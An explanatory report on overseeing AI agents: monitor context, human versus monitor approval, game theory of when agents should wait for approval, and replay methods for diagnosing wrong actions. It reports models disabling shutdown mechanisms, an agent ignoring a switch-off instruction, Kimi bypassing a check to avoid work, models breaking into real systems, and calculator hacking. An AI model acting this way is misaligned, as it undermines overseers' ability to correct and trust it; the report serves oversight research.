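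Anthropic gave the monitor more facts, including whether a repository, where a project's code is stored, is public or private. Uploading a company's code to its own private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak, and the commands can look much the same. Anthropic also showed the monitor the state of git, the software that tracks changes to the code, because a command that resets a project is harmless if the user has saved everything but destructive otherwise. It also gave the monitor clearer rules about handling confidential data.

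Apollo then tested the monitor on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The rules changed along with the facts, so not all of the improvement comes from what the monitor could see. Anthropic also warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

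These additions are short facts about the original that are directly relevant to whether an action is safe. For an invoice, the equivalent facts would be whether the full account number matches the vendor file, when someone last changed that file, and whether the company has paid this supplier before. A monitor could use all of these without reading the invoice.

### People compared with the monitor

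Anthropic also compared the monitor with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

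The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the monitor blocked 937, or 89%. The monitor blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped only 943. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate did not change.

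This is good evidence that a monitor notices an obviously dangerous command more reliably than a person working through a long series of routine requests. It is much weaker evidence about careful review by someone responsible for the system, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, which suits a monitor that sees little else. A payment to a forged account looks like any other payment, so the same experiment with invoices might turn out very differently. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so it could not measure how often the monitor or the testers would have blocked a safe one.

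In real use, Anthropic also found that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users had chosen which mode to work in, a model graded the harm, flagged sessions are not typical, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Despite the lower rate with the monitor, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

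What people see when asked to approve something may affect how closely they check it. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run individual actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, so some of the plan rejections are surely matters of taste.

### Directing attention to the right evidence

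People can also miss a fault when they have everything they need to find it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. They could read the requirements and the code, run the code on their own examples and question the agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

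In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but they examined a risk connected with the requirements in only 40. They produced evidence of the fault in 35 tasks and recognised it in 30. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

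The researchers planted these faults, and participants' success at finding them ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. But participants were held back by not knowing which case to try, rather than by a lack of access to the data.

A reassuring summary can discourage people from looking for that case. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The word "Match" on the approval screen for the forged invoice could have the same effect. Showing the two full account numbers side by side, with the differing digits marked, is safer than relying on the reviewer to question the result of a check.

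Automated judges benefit from selection too. Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two earlier judges on 140 web tasks, using GPT-5.2 for all three. WebVoyager's judge receives up to 30 screenshots by default, and WebJudge receives up to five that seem relevant to the task as a whole. The Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement of the task. It wrongly passed 1% of failed runs, compared with 10% for WebVoyager's judge and 7% for WebJudge, and it wrongly failed fewer successful runs than either. The three also score runs differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone.

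*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors on long tasks and found that organising their material around the agent's behaviour and the supporting evidence usually helped. Yet monitors that retrieved better evidence sometimes understood the agent's decision less well. An approval screen should therefore show the evidence and also state what the action will do, such as "this sends $4,800 to an account we have never paid".

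### The least an overseer must see

How much data an overseer needs depends on the fault. An overseer can recognise some dangerous actions from a single command, but can't detect a merge without seeing the original. The table gives the minimum data needed to detect each fault, though an overseer with that data may still miss the fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Least an overseer must see |
|---|---|---|
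| The action goes beyond the request | The agent deletes shared code when asked to tidy up | The user's request and the proposed action |
| The action is safe in one place and harmful in another | The agent uploads code to a public repository | The request, the action and the relevant fact about the destination |
| The action uses a wrong value | A payment goes to 9385 4471 | The real value and a trusted record to compare it with |
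| The agent invented a value | The agent cancels a job that nobody named | The action and everything the agent could have taken the value from |
| The agent ignored something it saw | The agent pays despite seeing ACCOUNT-3 and ACCOUNT-4 | The agent's instructions, its view and its action |
| The transform merged or split values | Two accounts both become ACCOUNT-3 | The original values and the agent's view of them |
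| The agent falsely reports success | The agent claims to have applied a filter | The state of the software after the action |
| The agent did something extra | The agent records three videos instead of one | The request and the stored state before and after |
| A fact is missing from the agent's data | The company paid the same invoice four months ago | The full records, including those outside the agent's view |
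| The agent's policy doesn't suit the transform's error rate | The agent pays every invoice that looks new when most duplicates look new too | The error rate, the costs of each mistake and what the agent knew about them |

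## Deciding when the agent should wait for approval

If an agent never stops for approval, nobody can prevent its mistakes, but if it stops before every step, the reviewer soon approves without reading. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on more than one party, can help a company decide when the agent should wait. The right choice depends largely on what the agent and the reviewer can each see.

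### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a single decision. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be negative. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait while the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent aims at whatever is best for the person but is unsure of U. The person knows U and allows the action only if it isn't harmful. Waiting is then never worse than deciding alone:

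E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whether the agent should wait depends on how the average result of waiting compares with the better of acting and switching off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting yields 2 on average and switching off yields 0, but waiting yields 6 because the person blocks the action when its value is negative. If the agent already knew the action's value, it would gain nothing by waiting.

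### Different views of the same decision

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues removed this assumption. In the file-deletion example, only the user knows the system's version, and only the agent knows whether its code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

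| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, the average of −1 and +5 is +2, so the user agrees. Since each version is equally likely, always waiting yields 1 on average.

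The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when it has modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The user refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and allows it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The improvement comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would have refused because the code might have been modern.

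An agent can have good reason not to ask for approval even when it shares the user's goals and the user is perfectly rational. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user could refuse both harmful combinations, and always waiting would yield 2.

### When the agent can always wait

For a company that alters its agent's data, the most useful result is from Garber and colleagues. They prove that some optimal plan has the agent always wait for approval if its view is a garbling of the reviewer's, meaning that it adds nothing to what the reviewer sees. This condition rules out cases where the two views have independent errors.

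Suppose the reviewer makes every decision from the original. Learning what the agent saw would tell the reviewer nothing more about whether a payment is right, so no plan that uses both views can do better than the best decision based on the original alone. If the agent decides some cases itself, it must treat originals that look identical in its view the same way, even if the reviewer could tell them apart. Leaving those cases to the reviewer can't make the decisions worse and may prevent a mistake, as it would with the forged Marsh Lane invoice.

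Other optimal plans may involve less waiting. If the reviewer would approve a certain kind of payment whatever the original showed, the agent could make it without asking. The result also depends on what the reviewer looks at. The payments agent receives past payments along with each invoice, so a reviewer who reads only the invoice lacks information the agent has, even if the reviewer could easily open those past payments.

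If the reviewer's view adds nothing to the agent's, there is an optimal plan in which the agent never waits. An approval screen built entirely from the agent's own material therefore adds no new information to the decision. The screen may still be useful because a real agent can misread its own data, a possibility the model leaves out.

Both results rest on these assumptions:

- The agent and the reviewer have the same goals.
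- The reviewer is rational and makes the best decision the available data allows.
- Asking and answering cost nothing.
- There is only one decision, with no later chance to act or learn.
- Both parties know how the set-up works, including how likely each case is and what each of them can see.

### Why better information can mean fewer requests

Garber and colleagues show that an agent should sometimes wait less often when the reviewer learns more or the agent learns less, the opposite of what one might expect. In a variant of the file-deletion example, the user has one of three versions and the agent has one of two kinds of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

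| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The four results for versions 1.0 and 1.1 average −0.75, so the user refuses both and approves version 2.0. The agent's best plan is to wait for approval whichever kind of code it has, which yields (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

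Now suppose the user sees the full version number. Version 1.1 averages +0.5, so the user also agrees to run the code there. The user's answers are right for code B, because they block only the −5. For code A they are wrong on two versions, allowing the −2 and blocking the +1. Across the three versions, code A yields a total of 1 if the agent waits and 2 if it runs the code without asking. The agent therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, which raises the average to 8/6, or 4/3.

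Giving the agent less information can have the same effect. In another example, an agent offers to fix the bugs in a program, and only the programmer knows whether they are a novice or an expert. For a novice, the offer is worth +2 if there are few bugs, +3 if there are some and +4 if there are many. For an expert, the values are −4, −1 and +2. An agent that can distinguish all three levels should wait if there are few or some bugs and act alone if there are many.

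If a transform merges "some" and "many", the agent has to treat them alike. The expert's average for the merged cases is +0.5, so the best plan is to act alone in both and wait only when there are few bugs. The agent waits less often even though it has less information, and the average result falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

A plan determines the combinations in which the action goes ahead. Better information allows new sets of combinations, and the best set may require the agent to wait more or less often. In the example with three versions, knowing the full version number lets the parties avoid the −5 outcome and still allow the action in every other combination, but only if the agent runs code A without asking.

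This is consistent with the earlier result, which applies only when the agent has no information beyond what the reviewer has. In both examples the agent sees something the user doesn't, such as the kind of code. Showing the user the full version number doesn't change that, but showing the code as well would make it optimal again for the agent to always wait.

Garber and colleagues also prove that better information never lowers the average result of the best plan. The number of approval requests can still fall after a real improvement, so a company shouldn't use it to measure safety.

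Letting the agent send short messages can also reduce how often it waits. In one example with three possible agent views, the agent should always wait if it can't send a message. If it can choose between two messages, it should act alone most of the time. With three messages, which are enough to identify its view exactly, it can again always wait. So adding a one-word reason to an approval screen may have a different effect from showing everything the agent saw.

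### A request as a warning

When the agent knows something the reviewer can't see, its request for approval can itself be a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that takes goods from high shelves. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the operator on the floor can't see, so a fast grasp would probably topple the load.

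A safe grasp is worth +430 on average and a dangerous one −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, so the expected value is:

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49

Because this is positive, the operator would let the grasp go ahead. The operator would intervene only if the chance of danger were above 430/1,270, or about 34%. In this model, the operator can stop the robot only after it asks, and each request reduces the payoff by 100. The robot predicts that the operator would approve, so it proceeds without asking, and the load probably falls.

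Both parties have acted sensibly given what they know and expect, yet both would have preferred to stop. If they had agreed that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, a request would raise the operator's estimate of the danger from 30% to 100%. The expected value of the grasp would then fall from +49 to −840, and the operator would stop it.

The robot also has to consider how much the operator cares about an accident. Tong supposes that the robot assigns a 50% chance to the operator having the values above and a 50% chance to the operator wanting even a dangerous grasp to go ahead. Asking about a dangerous grasp then gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of grasps are dangerous, the average gain over all grasps is 96. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would stop a dangerous grasp is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how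 common danger is, because the robot asks only when danger is present.

Real warnings include false alarms. Suppose the robot also asks before a fraction f of safe grasps. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the chance of danger after a request is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

If f is 20%, this is about 68%, so an operator who cares about accidents still stops the grasp. But some of the stopped grasps are safe, so the average gain falls from 96 to about 52. The gain reaches zero when the robot asks before about 44% of safe grasps.

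The rarer dangerous actions are, the fewer false alarms a robot can raise before the operator should start approving its requests. If only 5% of grasps are dangerous, that point comes when the robot asks before more than about 10% of safe grasps. Careless approval can therefore occur even when operators aren't tired. If nearly every request concerns a safe action, approving is reasonable because a request is little evidence of danger.

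The operator might also learn from experience. Each grasp on the damaged shelf has a 90% chance of causing an accident that would never happen on a sound shelf, so the operator would probably discover the danger after one or two grasps. With a clear warning, the operator can learn of the danger without an accident. Tong describes the same problem with a coding agent that finds a hidden fault in a login system while its supervisor, a chief executive without technical training, can't read the code.

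There is some evidence that an agent and its overseer can learn when to ask and when to intervene. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) trained two language models together, one as the agent and one as the overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at risky points and the overseer learned to intervene there, which reduced safety violations. But a model played the human, so the experiment doesn't show that people would learn to respond the same way.

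### Setting the threshold

Current guides to building agents usually recommend simpler rules. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks for approval if its chance of success falls below a fixed threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action would exceed a spending limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules block the dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides on the rest.

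It is sensible for the agent to ask for approval when an action is irreversible or exceeds a spending limit, but its confidence is a poor guide when a transform has altered its data. With the forged invoice, the agent would have good reason to be confident, so a confidence threshold would never trigger a request. The company therefore has to include the transform's measured rate of merges and splits when it estimates the chance of a mistake.

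Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent decide whether to ask the user by comparing the expected benefit of asking with the effort it takes the user to answer, instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer has value as information only if it changes what the agent believes, what it may do, or which action is best.

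The duplicate invoices show how to make the comparison. As before, paying a duplicate costs $4,000 and holding a genuine invoice costs $100. Suppose that asking takes $5 of the reviewer's time, and the reviewer wrongly holds 2% of genuine invoices. Let p be the chance, given the agent's view and the transform's error rate, that an invoice is a duplicate, and let r be the share of duplicates the reviewer catches. The average costs in dollars are:

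- Pay without asking: 4,000p
- Hold without asking: 100(1 − p)
- Ask: 5 + 4,000p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)

Asking is cheapest within the following ranges:

| Duplicates the reviewer catches | Pay without asking below | Hold without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.19% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.35% | 4.4% |
| 14% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The last row uses roughly the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment, although invoices are a different task. The range where asking helps narrows a lot as the reviewer becomes less reliable. Suppose 5% of invoices are duplicates and the transform makes them all look new. Holding every invoice costs $95 per invoice. Asking about every invoice costs about $7 per invoice if the reviewer catches every duplicate, $27 if the reviewer catches 90%, and $107 if the reviewer catches half.

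The amount at stake also changes the threshold. If paying a duplicate cost only $40, the chance of a duplicate would have to exceed about 18%, instead of 0.19%, to justify asking a reviewer who catches 90% of them. A single confidence threshold for all invoices would be wrong for many of them.

The company should also consider what the reviewer can add to the decision:

| Relation between the views | Example | Rule |
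|---|---|---|
| The agent's view adds nothing to the reviewer's | The reviewer reads the invoice and records behind the placeholders | Ask whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost |
| The reviewer's view adds nothing to the agent's | The screen shows only a summary of the agent's material | Show the reviewer more, or let the agent decide within set limits |
| Each sees something the other doesn't | The robot detects a damaged bracket | Send the relevant fact with the request, and avoid false alarms |
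| Both lack the deciding fact | An earlier payment is in a ledger that neither has opened | Get the record or hold the payment |

When an agent stops because of something only it can see, its approval request should explain why it stopped in this case. *A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for messages from agents to people, requires each request to include its reason, the context and the input the agent needs. Where possible, the reason should be something the reviewer can check, such as a sensor reading.

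If several agents share a reviewer, each request also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study purchasing agents that lack a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. Each agent can search old orders for it, ask the manager or continue with other parts of the task. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, since it can keep working while it waits. If it finds the detail before the manager answers, it can withdraw the question.

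Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately always gives the best order for answering questions. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 artificial cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. But they assume the manager's answers are always correct, so the method doesn't account for reviewers who get tired or careless.

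### Where real reviewers break the assumptions

An agent can have a reason not to wait for approval, because people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. But the agent may wrongly conclude that the person is mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can lose its incentive to accept correction if errors in its design give it a false picture of what the person values. For example, a payments agent that overestimates the harm of late fees might treat a reviewer's decision to hold an invoice as a mistake.

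An agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, but in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent with too much uncertainty asks so often that it becomes inefficient. Smaller requests are easier to judge than long plans, but there are more of them. In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. The robot would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

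They also show that an agent with more than one decision to make may ignore an instruction to switch off. Suppose an agent has 100 turns and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The agent may do better by staying on and proposing the second action on its next turn. Adding a third reply, "wait", lets the person reject an action without ending the task. An approval screen should likewise separate "don't make this payment" from "stop the agent".

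Reviewers may also ignore what a request implies. Suppose a grasp on one kind of shelf is worth +2 if the bracket is sound and −3 if it is damaged, and the agent asks only when the bracket is sound. A reviewer who doesn't know this averages the two values, gets −0.5, and refuses. In a similar example from Garber and colleagues, showing such a reviewer more detail lowers the average result from 1/2 to 1/3, because the reviewer starts refusing good actions. The company therefore has to tell reviewers what triggers a request as well as show them the data.

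In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead designs an agent that puts waiting for the human ahead of succeeding at its task. In the game with different views, this agent always waits, whatever each side sees and even if the human makes mistakes. A company can get much the same result for payments by having its software block any unapproved transfer, so that waiting doesn't depend on the agent's incentives.

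But Nayebi also proves that an agent that always waits for approval can still leave people worse off on average. Nayebi rules this out by assuming that the reviewer stops every action that looks worse than doing nothing, and that doing nothing is not itself harmful on average. Even a reviewer who meets that standard will approve the forged invoice if the screen shows only placeholders.

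## Finding out why an agent took a wrong action

Some wrong payments will get past any approval screen, and the company then has to find out why the agent made them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. It also says that being able to track what agents do and understand incidents afterwards is increasingly critical, because nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as intended.

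### Three explanations for one payment

Suppose the agent pays both the emailed copy and the paper copy of a $4,800 invoice from Marsh Lane Printing. There are three possible explanations:

- The agent's view was misleading. As in the earlier example of a split, the copies became INVOICE-7 and INVOICE-12, so the second looked new.
- The agent reasoned badly. It saw INVOICE-7 on both copies and had the earlier payment in its view, but overlooked it.
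- The agent had a wrong aim. It noticed the earlier payment and paid anyway, because it was pursuing something other than its task, such as clearing as many invoices as possible.

A reviewer with the originals sees two copies of one invoice and two payments in all three cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating AI models, describes an experiment with the same difficulty. One agent had instructions to send money to jack.thompsom instead of the user's friend, jack.thompson. Another agent did the honest task, and the researchers then changed every "thompson" in its record to "thompsom". Both records show a payment to the wrong person, and the investigator has to incriminate the first agent and clear the second.

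The right fix depends on why the agent took the wrong action. If the agent's view of the data was misleading, the transform needs repair. Bad reasoning calls for clearer instructions, an extra check or a better model. A wrong aim is harder to fix, because the agent may find a way around a simple check. In the essay's example, an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was deliberately escaping oversight, it would probably get around the filter.

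Alarming behaviour can have an innocent cause. The essay lists ten cases, including one in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the maths. The cases were chosen to support the essay's argument, so they don't show how often innocent explanations are right.

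### Recovering and checking the view

Staff start with the exact text and images that the model received when it ordered the payment. Running the invoice through the transform again may give a different result, because the software or the mapping table may have changed since then. Staff then compare each placeholder in the recorded view with its original value to check for merges and splits.

Even if they find a split, it may not have caused the payment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite a study of 150 agent runs in which failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs.

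A raw percentage can be misleading. In an analysis of a collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services. That figure mostly reflected the collection's design rather than a particular weakness, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attacks that way. Similarly, if 80% of the duplicates an agent paid contained a split, the company should check the duplicates the agent correctly held. If 80% of those also contained a split, the splits probably weren't the cause.

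### Replaying the decision

A replay gives more direct evidence. The company restores the situation just before the payment and runs the agent several times on the recorded view, then several times on a copy with only the fault repaired. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) writes this comparison as

aᵣ ~ M(· | c) and ãᵣ ~ M(· | c̃), for r = 1, …, N

Here c is the recorded view, c̃ is the edited one, and aᵣ and ãᵣ are the actions the model M chooses in the r-th of N replays. Comparing only the next action keeps later events from affecting the result. For cases where nobody knows where a long task started to go wrong, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes software that reruns one step at a time and measures how much the final results change.

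Replaying the agent on the unedited view is a necessary control, because an agent may succeed on a second try with no help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave 13 models the records of 62 failed tasks in a simulated retailer's back office and asked each model to replace one action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A test without the control would have counted these successes as repairs.

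In one task, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

The repaired view should differ from the recorded one only in the suspected fault. For the duplicate invoice, that means changing INVOICE-12 to INVOICE-7 wherever it appears. Replaying the agent on the original also restores the supplier's name, the real account numbers and perhaps the layout, any of which could change the decision. Replaying on the original is more useful when the repaired view doesn't change the decision and staff suspect another fault in the transform. But the company can run that test only with a model it is allowed to show the private data.

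The same method works when the data is misleading for reasons other than privacy. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a coding error that the model Gemma may have made because the code's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. In Anthropic's summary of this research, each such edit is tested on 30 responses, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

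The replay must also start before the split first had any effect, and the company should restore the files and records from that point. If the agent has already written "INVOICE-12 is new" in its notes, repairing the label afterwards leaves a note that contradicts the view. If it has already entered the invoice in the accounts as new, the accounts are wrong too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against combining a repaired history with a world that the error has already changed, because the agent could never have met that combination.

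| On the recorded view | On the repaired view | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually pays | It usually holds | The fault in the view caused the payment |
| The agent usually pays | It usually pays | A persistent reasoning error, a wrong aim, or another fault in the view |
| The agent sometimes pays | It pays less often | The fault made a reasoning error more likely |
| The agent rarely pays | It rarely pays | An occasional reasoning error, or a replay that differs from the real run |

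If the view has no fault, only the left-hand column applies. The first result doesn't fully excuse the agent. If its instructions said that the transform hides most duplicates, it was still unreasonable to pay an invoice just because it looked new.

A change can prevent the payment without addressing its cause. An instruction to compare amounts and dates might stop the agent from paying the duplicate, even though the split caused the error. Canale and Soulis make the same point about their own scores, which credit any action that rescues the task.

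The results suggest that models can help investigators but can't replace the replays. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, and every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. A model may also be better at explaining failures than at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections gained 45 points when it knew a run had failed, but 31 when it had to step in while watching the run.

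### A hundred duplicate payments

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company finds its agent has made 100 duplicate payments. Splits caused 80 of them, bad reasoning caused 18, and a wrong aim caused 2. The company identifies the 80 splits by checking the views, then replays those cases on repaired views and confirms that the agent would have held the invoices. For each of the remaining 20 payments, the odds are 9 to 1 that the cause was bad reasoning rather than a wrong aim.

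The company then replays each of the 20 cases five times, using its recorded view. Suppose an agent that reasoned badly pays again in 30% of replays, and an agent with a wrong aim pays again in 90%.

| | Bad reasoning | Wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 18 | 2 |
| Chance of paying again in one replay | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of paying again in all five | 0.24% | 59% |
| Expected number that repeat all five times | 0.04 | 1.18 |

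If a payment repeats five times out of five, the odds in favour of bad reasoning become

9 × (0.3 / 0.9)⁵ = 9 / 243 = 1 / 27

They have moved from 9 to 1 for bad reasoning to 27 to 1 for a wrong aim.

This works only because the company checked the views first. An agent that sees a duplicate as a new invoice will probably pay it every time. If the company had replayed all 100 payments without looking for splits, the agent would have repeated about 81 of them all five times, and only about one of those would have involved a wrong aim.

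The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure, and some honest mistakes recur much more often than that. Canale and Soulis collected failures that agents had repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they replayed each failure five times from before the first irreversible action, the agents failed again about 96% of the time. That rate is partly due to selection, since they kept only failures that recurred in at least four of the five replays. In replays from randomly chosen steps, the rate was about 72%.

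Suppose 3 of the 18 reasoning errors repeat 96% of the time and the other 15 repeat 17% of the time. The average is still about 30%, but those three errors account for most of the payments that repeat five times out of five. The odds that such a payment came from bad reasoning rather than a wrong aim are about 2 to 1. A payment that always repeats therefore deserves further investigation, but the repetition doesn't prove that the agent had a wrong aim.

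### Testing for a wrong aim

Further tests have to change something that would matter to an agent with a particular aim. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure in which investigators first read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then change its environment to test them.

In an example from the essay on warning shots, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a software project, but errors already in the code blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by finding a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding work. When the researchers asked it what someone else should do in that situation, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it hadn't misunderstood the task.

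The researchers also let the model, Kimi, choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. A model trying to hide its shortcuts should choose a narrower review more often after taking one than after honest work, but Kimi never showed this pattern. The researchers concluded that Kimi did tend to avoid effort, but found no substantial evidence that it knowingly defied the user. They warn that it may have suspected a test or found the choice confusing.

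AISI used a related method, varying 12 features of its test scenarios. Six would matter to an agent trying to preserve itself or gain resources, such as a threat to its continued operation or the presence of monitoring. The other six included incidental details such as the date. For the payments agent, a company could vary whether the instructions mention a target for invoices cleared, or whether they say that nobody will check the payments. If either change makes the agent pay more of the duplicates it can recognise, it is less likely that the agent simply overlooked them.

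An agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it investigated its models' behaviour in several security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Based on the models' written reasoning, Anthropic first reported that they had apparently believed everything was simulated. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

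Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, in only about 1% of its steps did the model's reasoning contain a clear statement that the systems were real. So although the instructions were misleading, the model also interpreted the other evidence in a biased way.

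Anthropic then edited the evidence and replayed the model's decisions. At one point in the record, adding stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted harmfully stayed at about 45%. When one line stated that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its planned route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it acted recklessly to finish its task, but found no goal beyond the task. A single real incident can therefore involve a misleading view, bad reasoning and a disregard for limits.

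The investigation also shows why a single run is a poor guide to what an agent usually does. Another Anthropic model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Questioning the models was also unreliable, because their answers depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

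### When replays mislead

A replay may differ from the real run in ways that are hard to see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once they saved that position too, every copy matched the original run. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change an agent's decisions.

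A company should therefore compare at least some replays with the original run as well as with each other, and decide what to compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in a simulated set of phone apps. With the recorded settings, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised the number of matches to 68.

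Most of the extra mismatches were harmless differences in text, such as the expiry details of a login. The two methods matched 66 and 70 runs when judged only by database changes and test results. But in the four runs that made up the difference, the printed output and test results looked right while the database contents were wrong. When reviewing a replayed payment, staff should check what the software wrote to the accounts as well as the screen output.

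Differences in the environment can also cause large errors when investigators use replays to estimate how often something happens. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a new OpenAI model to replay the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and predict how the model would misbehave after release. Their worst prediction was for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. They expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been differences between the replay environment and the real product.

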